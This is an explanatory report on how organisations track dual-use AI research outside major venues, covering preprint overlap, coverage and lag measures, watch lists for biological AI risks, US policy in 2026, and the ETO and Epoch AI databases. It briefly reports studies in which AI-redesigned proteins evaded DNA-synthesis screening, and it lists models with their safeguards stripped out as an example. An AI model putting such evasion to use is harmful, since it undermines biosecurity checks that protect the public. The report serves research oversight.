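# Tracking dual-use AI research published outside major venues

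## What dual-use AI research is and where it appears

Dual-use AI research is artificial intelligence research whose results people could readily use for serious harm as well as for benefit. A tracker is an organisation or system that collects and sorts research to follow a field. It may be a government office, an academic group, or a script that reads new papers every night. Trackers rely on bibliographic indexes, which are databases of publication records such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. These indexes routinely cover the leading peer-reviewed conferences and journals, the "major venues". But much AI research appears elsewhere first, and some never reaches a major venue.

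A user of a protein-design model, for example, names a target, such as a receptor on the surface of a cell, and the model returns amino-acid sequences that should fold into something that binds to it. Drug developers want this capability, but someone looking for a better toxin might too, and the model's weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) contain nothing that separates the two uses.

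An AI tool that finds software flaws reads a program's code, identifies places where the program may mishandle its input, and tests them by trying to make the program crash. A maintainer who runs the tool first can repair the flaw, but an attacker who gets there first can use it to break in.

A training method that makes general models stronger is hard to classify. Suppose a group finds a way of rewarding a language model for correct reasoning that improves its performance in mathematics, programming and biology. The paper contains no pathogen or exploit, and the group may have tried the method only on school mathematics, but anyone who applies it gets a model that is also better at the harmful tasks. A loose reading of the definition would cover nearly all progress in AI, so its scope depends heavily on the word "readily". Lists of research of concern exist partly to settle such cases.

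The European Union's definition of dual use covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) point out in *Thorny Roses* that this fits only some projects in language technology. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of something its makers developed without meaning harm. This excludes accidental harms, such as gender bias in machine translation, and work whose main purpose is harmful. A definition based on intent is inconvenient for tracking, because papers and repositories seldom show the motives behind them. The life sciences have a narrower policy category, dual-use research of concern, for work that someone could misapply, with little modification, to cause serious harm.

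Authors are not much help in identifying dual-use research. When Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language-technology professionals in 2022, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and nearly a third took no steps against misuse. The sample is small (48 complete answers) and probably leans towards people who already cared about the question, so the true figures could well be worse.

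Tracking research means watching for new methods, models and tools as their makers describe or release them, often before they have any users. Monitoring a deployed system, by contrast, means watching what a finished product does and how people use it, including the requests they send, the safeguards they get round and the incidents that follow. Tracking research gives an earlier but less certain warning, since a worrying paper may lead to nothing.

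### The places a result can appear

Computer scientists formally publish their work mainly at conferences, whereas most other scientists use journals. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 1,206 in 2014. A programme committee sends each submission to several reviewers, who score it. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) describes how ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has an official called an area chair decide on submissions when the scores don't settle the outcome.

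Conferences differ in how much of their review record they make public. ICLR leaves its record open, including for rejected papers, which allowed Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) to assemble scores, comments, authors' replies and decisions for 28,358 submissions over nine years in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* NeurIPS, a conference of similar standing, releases the reviews of papers it accepts, and *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) notes that authors can choose to release the reviews of their rejected papers. Records of rejected papers matter for tracking dual-use research because a committee can reject a working attack tool as unoriginal.

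At journals, an editor and outside referees review a paper before it is published, which can take up to a year or so. The published paper has a final version, a date and a permanent identifier. Journals have traditionally kept referees' reports private, though *Nature* announced in June 2025 that it would publish all of its own. Workshops, which are small meetings that often run alongside a conference, are much less formal. Their organisers usually review submissions lightly, and many publish no proceedings, so the only record of a result may be a file on the workshop's page or a title in its programme.

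A preprint server is a public archive that posts papers before or without peer review. Staff or volunteers screen submissions for basic problems such as plagiarism and offensive content, and papers typically appear within a few days, according to Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Everyone Else Does It*. A few servers, chiefly in biology, also screen for dual-use risk. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) points out that these archives lack the oversight of journals and conference committees. That is also why they are fast. Their records are excellent for tracking because each paper has a date and a version history. If an author withdraws a paper, arXiv, the largest server for computer science, keeps the original and adds a notice. arXiv now holds over 3 million submissions, and computer science accounts for the largest share of those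 added each month, according to *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026).

Everything else public counts as a non-standard venue, and here the checks before release are mostly the author's own.

- **Company sites.** The company decides what goes up, after whatever internal review it chooses to hold. It can edit or remove the page later without leaving a trace.
- **Code repositories.** Nobody judges the science. The repository logs each change with a date, which makes a good record until the owner rewrites or deletes it.
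- **Model hubs.** These are websites, such as Hugging Face, where people share trained models for download. An uploader normally adds a short description (a "model card"), and its quality is up to the uploader.
- **Forums.** Moderators may step in, usually after the fact. The post has a date and an author's name, not always a real one.

The same piece of work often turns up in several of these places, and its first appearance is the one that matters for warning.

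### How far preprints and conference papers overlap

A bit more than half of machine learning conference papers are also on arXiv, so a tracker that reads only arXiv would miss many of them. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched a May 2026 copy of arXiv's records for the 13,726 ICLR 2026 submissions that received a final decision, whether accepted or rejected, and matched 61.9%. Authors had posted 37.8% of the submissions before review began in October 2025, another 13.4% before the decisions came out in late January, and 10.8% after that. The remaining 5,222 had no match, but some may be on arXiv under a different title, which would make the real overlap somewhat higher.

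In a figure that still circulates, Sutton and Gong (2017) found 23% of that year's papers from 63 selective computer-science conferences on arXiv, up from 1% ten years before. Comparing that 23% with 62% exaggerates the shift, because the 23% averages over fields with very different habits. At ICML, another machine-learning conference, 65% of the papers accepted in 2017 were already on arXiv, and 48% had gone up before the conference announced its decisions. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors had posted over half of ICML 2023 submissions before they saw their reviews. For ICLR 2026, 51% of submissions were posted before decisions. The exact trend is hard to read because the 2017 figures cover accepted papers and the later ones cover all submissions. Still, the share of machine-learning papers posted before decisions seems to have settled at around half some time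 ago, and a tracker shouldn't count on the rest being posted that early.

Elsewhere, the habit of posting preprints is still spreading. One of the 15 academics whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed, a language-technology researcher, used to post papers only after acceptance but now posts them earlier because the field's main conference dropped its rule against doing so. Two others had never posted a preprint.

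Security research, the field that produced the flaw-finding tool, is much less visible in advance. *TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) matched 742 of 2,537 papers (29.2%) from the four top security conferences of 2024 and 2025 to an arXiv preprint. These preprints appeared a median of 154 days before the conference. The search covered only arXiv's cryptography and security category, so it missed preprints filed under machine learning and those on the separate archive that cryptographers run. Even with a generous allowance for these omissions, someone tracking only arXiv would first see many security papers at the conference. They could also miss papers on biological design models, which may well be posted to bioRxiv, the life-sciences server, instead.

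A tracker could also try the reverse, reading the proceedings and skipping the preprints. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, followed 141,961 computer-science preprints from 2008 to 2017 and found that 66% later came out in a peer-reviewed venue under the same title and 11% under a changed one. They found no published version of the other 23%. A simple title match would also count each of the retitled 11% as two papers.

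That study's preprints are old, and many more are posted now. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) reports that the yearly number of computer-science papers on arXiv rose 12.3 times between 2010 and 2023, while formal publications in DBLP, the field's standard bibliography, only doubled. Part of the difference comes from researchers who publish formally and have started posting preprints as well, so not all of it is research that never reaches a venue.

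### Coverage, recall, precision and lag

Four measures describe how well a tracker performs, and people often confuse them. An example with ten invented papers shows how they differ. Suppose all ten come out in the same month, and a tracker collects as many as it can, then uses a filter, such as a keyword search, to choose which ones an expert should read.

| Paper | First appeared | Dual-use? | Entered the tracker | Chosen by the filter? |
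|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protein-design model | Preprint server | Yes | After 1 day | Yes |
| 2. Flaw-finding tool | Preprint server | Yes | After 1 day | Yes |
| 3. Training method | Company site | Yes | After 150 days | Yes |
| 4. Toxicity predictor | Preprint server | Yes | After 2 days | No |
| 5. Exploit-writing program | Code repository | Yes | Never | – |
| 6. Model with its safeguards stripped out | Model hub | Yes | Never | – |
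| 7. Image compression | Conference | No | After 30 days | No |
| 8. Survey of software testing | Preprint server | No | After 1 day | Yes |
| 9. Protein database for teaching | Journal | No | After 20 days | Yes |
| 10. Traffic forecasting | Workshop | No | Never | – |

Coverage is the share of all relevant research that the tracker has collected. Six of the ten papers are dual-use and the tracker has four of them, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Recall is the share of relevant items in the collection that the filter flags. It flags three of those four, so recall is 75%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. The filter flags five papers and three of them are dual-use, so precision is 60%.

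The expert reads three of the six dual-use papers that exist, or 50%, which is the tracker's coverage (67%) multiplied by its filter's recall (75%). A perfect filter would raise the number only to four, because papers 5 and 6 are not in the collection. A tracker's recall can be high even if its coverage is low, and coverage is much harder to establish because nobody has a list of the papers that were never collected.

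Raising a filter's precision usually lowers its recall. Barbieri and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a security preprint if any of its authors had already published at one of the four top conferences. It kept 1,872 of 5,185 preprints from 2023, including 298 of the 330 that later appeared at those conferences, for a recall of 90.3% and a precision of 15.9%. Applying the same test to the first author alone raised precision to 26.4% and cut recall to 41.8%. The experiment tested how well the filter predicted publication at those conferences, not how well it identified dangerous work. Such a filter also favours established researchers, which makes it poorly suited to finding work outside the major venues.

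Lag is the time between an item's first public appearance and its entry in the tracker. The four dual-use papers that the imaginary tracker collected have lags of 1, 1, 2 and 150 days. The median of 1.5 days makes the tracker look very fast, but it obscures the 150-day lag for the training method paper, which was on a company's site for five months before a conference version came out.

When a paper is missing from an index, an outside observer can't tell whether it will be added later or never. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) matched ICLR submissions to Semantic Scholar and found at least 96% of the papers from each of the years 2017 to 2020, but only 70.9% of those from 2025. The unmatched papers were mostly recent ones and rejected ones that never went on arXiv. The recent papers will probably be added in time, but the rejected ones may not be. Some index entries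 also lack abstracts. When Barbieri and colleagues looked up 200 security and survey papers in Semantic Scholar, they found entries for 199 but abstracts for only 163. A filter that reads abstracts is of little use for the rest.

The acceptable lag depends on the tracker's purpose. Five months is fine for counting papers by topic at the end of the year, but far too long for warning anyone, because others can copy the work quickly. If researchers release code and weights with the paper, anyone can download them. If they release only a description, a competent group has to rebuild the method, which may take days for a simple change to training. Sutton and Gong noted as early as 2017 that follow-on work had sometimes appeared before an influential paper reached its own conference, and had occasionally shared a session with it. Someone who sees a flaw-finding tool on the day it appears can still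 alert the maintainers of the software it works on, or ask the tool's developers to withhold the most dangerous part. Withholding it achieves very little once other people have copies.

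## Deciding which research to watch

A watch list is a written description of the research that a tracker means to collect. It defines what counts as relevant, which affects the tracker's scores, so a coverage figure means little without the list. In the invented example of ten papers, the tracker's coverage was 67%. It would have been 100% with the same collection if the watch list had left out standalone programs and modified models.

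These lists are mostly based on names (of pathogens, toxins and laboratory techniques), on capabilities, or on how much computing power or money went into a model.

### Names of agents and techniques

The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among some forty governments that coordinate their export controls, publishes lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment. An official can check a shipment against these lists without knowing much biology. American oversight of risky research long worked in a similar way. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the frameworks in force until this year as built around a limited list of regulated pathogens. This slightly oversimplifies the last of them, the 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (pathogens that someone has altered in a way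 that makes them more likely to cause a pandemic). That policy also named the experimental outcomes that called for review, and its stricter category applied whatever pathogen the researchers had started with.

Names are useful for tracking because a keyword search can check thousands of abstracts a night for them, and two people running the same search get the same results. Pannu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, grant that lists of pathogens set clear boundaries and are still useful for controlling access to whole organisms, but argue that such lists can't keep up with new technology and give people a false sense of security.

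A search for listed pathogens and toxins can miss a paper about a model that designs new proteins. The paper may describe the architecture, the public protein structures used for training, and a few tests on harmless targets, without mentioning any listed pathogen or toxin. A protein that a user later makes with the model may not be on any list, because nobody had made it before.

Researchers have already found a related weakness in the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders, which compares each order with known dangerous sequences. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which AI models redesigned proteins so that the sequence changed but the predicted function did not, and the redesigned versions got past the software. Developers could patch the software, and the redesigned proteins were not active enough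 in laboratory tests, so the studies did not produce a working weapon.

Lists of techniques go out of date in a similar way. Virologists used to learn which mutations let a virus infect a new host by passing it through a series of animals and seeing what changed. Hanke and colleagues report that models can increasingly predict such results. A search for "serial passage" finds the animal experiments but misses the models that replace them. Adding "protein design" to the list could catch those models, but it would also bring in a large part of modern drug discovery. Searches for names such as "influenza" also flag plenty of harmless work, such as forecasts of vaccine uptake.

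### US policy since May 2025

The US government has given up the list-based approach for its own funding decisions. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the 2024 policy and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. In June, NIH (2025), the main American funder of biomedical research, announced that it would terminate or suspend such projects. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026 and came out on 28 July.

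In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) applies a test with two parts. The first is whether the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or vaccination against it;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
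5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that has been eradicated or has died out.

The second part is whether the work could have significant negative consequences for society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Research that meets both parts gets no federal money. A new independent board must review research that might meet both.

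Small changes of wording matter to anyone who borrows these categories. NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025 reproduced the list in the president's order, which mentioned only the susceptibility of human populations. The final policy adds animals and plants, so a tracker that built its search terms from the order would have to widen them to catch work on crop diseases. The 2024 policy listed producing a novel toxin as an outcome, but the new list has no separate entry for it.

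Dropping the names has made the scope harder to predict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, the American microbiologists' society, objected to the policy's broadly defined categories. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. According to the same article, about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A tracker that adopts the seven outcomes should likewise expect its readers to disagree about borderline papers and to flag a good deal of ordinary infectious-disease research.

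Computational work mostly falls outside the prohibition. The policy applies if a project designs an agent on a computer and then plans to make it. A project that only builds models or software, or only designs new agents on a computer, is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so researchers at federally funded institutions still have to check such projects against the definitions. The 2024 policy recommended that institutions voluntarily weigh the risks and benefits of models that directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but the new policy has no similar recommendation.

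The policy instead includes a promise that the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presents this as a new oversight body, which seems generous because the policy gives the group no powers or criteria and doesn't require it to publish anything. The independent review board must report publicly on its recommendations every year. A tracker should read those reports, but they will contain little about models that never lead to a laboratory experiment.

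Some of this may become clearer once funding agencies issue guidance to research institutions. The policy gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to do so. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review arrangements are in place.

### Capabilities

A capability list describes what a model would let somebody do. Pannu and colleagues made theirs by writing down what an AI model might contribute to each outcome in the 2024 policy. For "alter the host range", the capability is designing genomes or proteins that turn an animal pathogen into a human one. For "decrease the ability to be detected", it is designing genetic sequences that keep their function but look unfamiliar to screening software. The list also covers laboratory methods that test many variants at once, because the results can become training data. So a dataset can belong on the watch list before anyone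 has trained a model on it.

The protein-design model that a pathogen list missed can now qualify, as long as someone reading the paper recognises what the model could do. Pannu and colleagues judged in 2025 that scientists had fully realised and validated only one of their examples, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity. A warning system needs a list that includes capabilities scientists have not yet demonstrated, but such a list gives the people building the filter very few real papers to test it on.

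Recognising a capability takes judgement, and the paper itself may not help. Hanke and colleagues, who want institutions to review risky biological models before anyone trains them, propose two triggers that a tracker could borrow. One applies when people can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern. This works well for single-purpose models such as EVEScape, which was built to predict which viral mutations evade the immune system. It works much less well for foundation models, which learn from a huge range of biological data and have no single purpose.

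The other trigger is that the model will be trained on sensitive data. A proposed scale called Biosecurity Data Levels sorts datasets into five tiers (0 to 4) by how much they could help a model acquire dangerous capabilities, and any dataset in tiers 1 to 4 triggers a review. This test is easier for a tracker to apply because a paper's methods section normally lists the training data. It can fail when a developer leaves out viral sequences and someone else later trains the model on them. That further training improves the model's performance on the risky tasks, so the tracker has to follow modified versions as well as originals.

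Both triggers could easily flag too much research. Hanke and colleagues say that most biological models so far pose no substantial risk, and they don't want reviews to delay these models. A tracker also can't shorten the list much by looking for models without safeguards, because a survey they cite found protections against misuse in fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 biological models.

A capability list also reflects its writers' priorities. Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first, reasoning that a toxin harms only the people it reaches while a transmissible virus keeps spreading. This order makes sense for governments with few evaluators, but it gives toxin-design models lower priority. Their list covers only biology, so anyone who also tracks research on software attacks needs a separate list of capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws or writing working exploits.

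### Compute and cost thresholds

A threshold replaces judgement with a number, usually the total arithmetic operations used to train a model. An executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Thresholds appeal to trackers because once a developer publishes the figure, sorting the model takes no further work. Databases of notable models, such as Epoch AI's, also use thresholds to decide what to include.

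However, similarly capable models can take very different amounts of computing to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. A threshold between the two would have caught Meta's model and missed DeepSeek's. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but the true figure would have to be about eleven times higher to match Meta's.

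Thresholds also go out of date quickly. The computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵, a tenth of the reporting limit, in a little over two years.

Developing the ideas behind the models takes even less compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half could have been developed with eight or fewer H100s, a type of AI chip that large developers use by the tens of thousands. The Transformer, the architecture behind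 nearly all current language models, was developed through experiments on a single machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, repeats the finding as "around half" of the innovations "developed using less than 8 H100 equivalents". That matches Barnett's result, but "developed" is slightly too strong. Barnett counted the experiments reported in the papers, and earlier failed attempts could have used far more compute. He also left out unpublished innovations at closed companies and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

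His figures describe past innovations, and the requirements are rising. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the number of operations used has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend holds, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A hardware threshold would then be more useful than it has been, though it would still miss the half of innovations that need the least hardware.

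Whether a limit is set on operations or on hardware also matters. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and needed only a short test. One of them, a method called ZeRO for spreading training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s for its test, so a limit on hardware might have caught it but a limit on operations would not have.

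Five of the dual-use items from the invented example show how differently the lists behave.

| Item | Named agents | Capabilities | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Missed, unless the paper names a listed agent | Caught, if a reader sees the possible use | Probably missed |
| Flaw-finding tool | Missed | Caught, if the list covers software attacks | Missed, if it runs on an existing model |
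| Training method | Missed | Missed, unless general ability counts | Missed, if the tests were small |
| Toxicity predictor | Caught only if it names a listed toxin | Caught | Probably missed |
| Model with its safeguards stripped out | Missed | Caught, if the list covers removing safeguards | Depends on whether the original training counts |

Capabilities are the best criterion here, but they take the most work to apply because somebody has to read the paper. A reasonable tracker would use names and thresholds for quick additional searches and judge relevance by the capability list.

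### Whether general capability research belongs on the list

The training method is the difficult case in the table, and people disagree about whether a tracker should watch all general methods like it.

The three main inputs to AI progress are computing power, data and algorithms. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that if only computing power were controlled, progress would continue through the other two. That is the case for watching research, and on this view watching only for dangerous applications seems too late. One improvement in training can raise a model's ability in both virology and hacking, and a tracker who waits for the virology paper has missed the cause. Scher doesn't say which research a halt should cover, though, so anyone drawing up a watch list still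 has to decide what to include.

The main objection is the volume of papers. Reading the 13,726 ICLR submissions for 2026 at ten minutes each would take nearly 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one conference. A large share of those papers try to make some model better at something, and if all of those count as dual-use, the label no longer helps anyone decide what to read first. Such a broad label may also alarm researchers who expect restrictions to follow. This worry is weaker, because watching a paper doesn't restrict anyone, and even the draft agreement that Scher builds on separates research that governments would monitor from research they would ban.

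The volume of research would not be a major obstacle if anyone could tell early which general results will matter. Barnett's catalogue suggests that important ideas often look small at first. Scher notes that many ideas do well in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that some of the most consequential innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A small experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against an idea, and reading every paper more carefully wouldn't change that.

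The objection about volume seems right for the main list, but the argument from causes still justifies a second, much shorter list of general methods with stricter entry conditions. This list could include methods that sharply cut the computing power needed for a capability already on the main list. It could also include methods for training a model across many scattered machines, which Scher mentions as research that could undermine chip monitoring. The tracker could add other general methods only after the developer of a leading open model adopts them, which is roughly how Barnett chose his 36.

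Waiting for adoption keeps the list short, but it can be too slow to give a useful warning. RMSNorm, which simplifies one step inside the network, appeared in 2019, and the earliest model in Barnett's catalogue did not come out until 2023.

### A worked entry

With a usable entry, a reader who has never met its author can decide what to keep and what to discard. The entry below is for a tracker that covers biology and combines the two triggers from Hanke and colleagues with part of the list by Pannu and colleagues.

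| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI models that predict or design immune escape or host range in viruses |
| Scope | Any public paper, code, model weights or dataset, in any language, where (a) people could reasonably expect the model to predict or design changes that help a virus evade immunity or infect a new host, or (b) the model learned from viral data in Biosecurity Data Levels 1 to 4. Include modified versions of existing models. No minimum for compute or cost. |
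| Examples | EVEScape; a general genome model that someone has trained further on viruses that infect humans; a dataset of laboratory tests showing which hosts many variants of a virus can infect |
| Exclusions | Forecasts of case numbers from health records; antibody-design models that treat the viral protein as fixed; laboratory studies that neither use an AI model nor produce data suited to training one; reviews with no new method or data |
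| Doubtful cases | Keep the item, mark it as doubtful and record the reason |
| Review date | 1 April 2027, or within two weeks of new US guidance or a change to the data levels |

Excluding antibody-design models is the most debatable choice. Hanke and colleagues point out that a model that designs antibodies against an influenza protein could also help someone improve the fit between a viral protein and a human receptor. Including every such model would fill the entry with drug research, so this tracker would put them under a separate entry for protein design, where a specialist can apply a different test. Without another entry to cover it, excluded research would go untracked.

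The review date is much earlier than the new US policy would suggest. That policy requires a review at least every four years, which is a long time for a field whose main policy document has just changed. When a review changes the scope, the tracker should apply the new wording to everything it has already collected and note the date of the change. Otherwise a wider definition will look like a sudden rise in dangerous research.

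## What the existing databases collect, and how

Most trackers copy records for their watch lists from other organisations' databases, which saves a lot of work but means they inherit the gaps in those databases. Two very different trackers publish detailed accounts of how they collect their data. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses software to gather hundreds of millions of articles, while Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has built a list of a few thousand models, largely by hand.

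### The Merged Academic Corpus

The documentation for ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus* describes a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints and working papers. Commercial licences prevent ETO from publishing the raw records, so outsiders see them only through ETO's tools, such as the Research Almanac, which charts research output by topic and country. The records come from five sources:

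- The Lens, a commercial database that also records which patents cite an article;
- arXiv;
- Semantic Scholar;
- OpenAlex;
- Papers with Code, a site that linked machine-learning papers to their code and test results, and closed in July 2025.

ETO's software normally pulls in new records weekly. The sources update their data anywhere from daily to quarterly, so a weekly run can still pick up a paper months late.

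The same paper often arrives from several sources, and the software has to recognise it. It first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, and sets aside generic records whose title, abstract or DOI (a permanent identifier) occurs more than ten times. It then treats two records as the same article if any of these is true:

1. they share at least two of the title, abstract, reference list and DOI;
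2. they share one of those four, plus either the year or the authors' last names;
3. their titles and abstracts, joined together, are almost identical and the year is the same.

Suppose the group behind the invented protein-design model posts a preprint in November and publishes it in a journal the following April under a new title. If the abstract hasn't changed, the two versions are matched by abstract and authors' names, and the corpus lists them as one article. If the journal version has its own DOI, and the referees had the authors rewrite the abstract and add references, the two versions are not matched and the corpus lists them as separate articles.

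The opposite mistake, merging two different papers, is more worrying for a tracker. The software removes numbers, so two papers by the same authors look like duplicates under the second rule if their titles differ only in a version number. ETO gives a merged article the most recent title and the earliest year, so the paper on the new model would keep its title but have the older paper's year. Such errors may well be rare, since ETO tested its rules against pairs of records that people had checked, but AI models often have numbered versions.

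The venue field has a similar weakness. If the sources list several venues for an article, ETO keeps whichever comes last in dictionary order. A paper on bioRxiv and in *Cell* would appear under *Cell*, but one on bioRxiv and in *Bioinformatics* would appear under bioRxiv. A quarter of the articles have no venue listed. Filtering by venue is therefore a poor way to find research published outside major venues.

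### How ETO tags subjects

Authors who post to arXiv choose subject labels for their papers, and arXiv's editors revise the labels where necessary. ETO trains five models on the titles and abstracts of these labelled papers, one each for AI, computer vision, language processing, robotics and cybersecurity. It then runs the models on the rest of the corpus from 2010 onwards. Any article that gets the vision, language or robotics tag also gets the AI tag.

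The models need an English title or abstract, because ETO found it too expensive to translate everything. About 68% of articles have an English title and 41% an English abstract, while 51% have no abstract in any language. The models can tag an article without an abstract, but they may have only a dozen words to work from. A title like "Predicting escape from neutralising antibodies" could describe a neural network or a set of test-tube experiments. The 51% figure covers every field and period in the corpus, and the share is probably much lower for recent AI papers, since arXiv papers come with abstracts.

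Training on arXiv could also make the AI model worse at recognising work published elsewhere. Computer scientists tend to name their method in the first sentence, whereas biologists may put it near the end. ETO's documentation doesn't break down the errors by field, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

ETO tags research on large language models differently, using a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to documentation last revised in August 2025) to summarise each article's title and abstract in one sentence and then classify the article as relevant or not from that summary. ETO runs this step only on articles that already have the AI tag, so it can't recover any that the AI tagging missed. AI safety has a separate classifier. To build it, ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used some of them to write 83 simple rules, most of which match keywords or similar patterns.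 ETO then used the rules to give rough labels to those articles and 15,000 others, and trained the classifier on the rough labels.

None of the tags covers dual-use research. The nearest substitute is to combine the AI tag with an academic field. ETO scores each article against 281 fields by comparing its text with Wikipedia articles on the field, and keeps the three best matches. Someone using the watch-list entry on immune escape could search for AI articles whose fields include virology. That search would also return forecasts of case numbers, which the entry excludes, and would miss a relevant paper that scores higher on three other fields. ETO describes the field scores as reliable in the aggregate but sometimes questionable for individual articles. They are therefore adequate for charting the growth of virology but less suitable for a warning system, which has to find individual articles.

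An outside tracker can use some of this work without access to the corpus. ETO's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex* is a free file, updated monthly, with the AI and other technology tags for works in OpenAlex. The AI tag can be true, false or null. Null means that the work had no English title or abstract, so the models never ran on it. Anyone who treats null as false will discard a large body of foreign-language research.

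### What the corpus leaves out

The corpus can include only research that its authors have made public and that one of its sources has picked up. ETO believes this covers the large majority of published research in English, but admits it can't know how much military and commercial research stays hidden. Coverage of Chinese journals is also incomplete, so ETO limits the Research Almanac to English-language articles.

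ETO's rule of thumb is that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. A new arXiv preprint could well reach the corpus within a week or two, but a journal article or author affiliations may take much longer. The corpus is therefore useful for finding recent preprints, but a drop in last year's total may reflect missing data rather than a fall in research.

Of the six dual-use items in the invented example, the corpus would probably include the three preprints and, after a delay, the training method. It would never include the exploit-writing program in a code repository or the modified model on a model hub, because they aren't articles.

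### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Its *Inclusion* page sets three conditions for entry: a model must have reliable documentation, include a learning component, and have been trained. The documentation can be an announcement or a news article, so the database can include models that no paper describes.

Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of six further criteria. These include the thresholds for citations and cost, so strictly those thresholds decide which models are notable, not which ones enter the database. The page isn't entirely consistent about this, because one of its examples is a paper that Epoch AI leaves out for failing every notability criterion. In practice, models don't seem to need to be notable to enter. Epoch AI's *Records* page, which has a larger count of 3,731 models, shows a notability criterion for only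 1,128 of them (30%).

Suppose a university group spends $500 to further train an open protein model to predict which mutations would help an animal virus bind to human cells. The group posts a preprint on bioRxiv and the weights on a model hub. A year later, the paper has 12 citations and the model has a few hundred users.

| Criterion | What Epoch AI requires | The virus model |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Documentation, a learning component, actual training | Passes |
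| Citations | Over 5,000 | Fails |
| Training cost | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the costliest model so far if that is more | Fails |
| Use | Over a million monthly users | Fails |
| State of the art | Good reason to think it was the best model for a task of genuine interest | Possible |
| Historical significance | A significant advance, such as a direct influence on later models | Too early to tell |
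| Staff discretion | As notable as models that meet the other criteria | Possible |

The cost criterion gets stricter as the largest models get more expensive. If the most expensive model so far cost $500 million to train, a model must have cost at least $5 million to qualify. The virus model cost far less than that, so the rising threshold hardly affects it.

The model is most likely to qualify under the state-of-the-art criterion. Epoch AI normally requires a leading score on a recognised benchmark, which must have 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Even a small field may have a benchmark that meets the last condition. If the group tested the model only on its own laboratory measurements, staff could still accept other convincing evidence, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model whose developers compared it with others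 on a weather database.

Epoch AI could therefore add the virus model to its database, and could even count it as notable, but somebody has to find it first. It searches literature reviews, histories of AI, highly cited conference papers, the bibliographies of notable papers and older datasets, and takes suggestions from contributors. For new releases, it monitors the news, the main AI laboratories and benchmarks. All of these methods could easily miss a bioRxiv preprint with 12 citations. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Its coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018, which account for 2,337 of the entries, and it expects coverage of more specialised fields to be worse.

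When a family contains many related models, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most computing power and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. This keeps thousands of near-copies out of the database, but it also makes models with small modifications less likely to be included.

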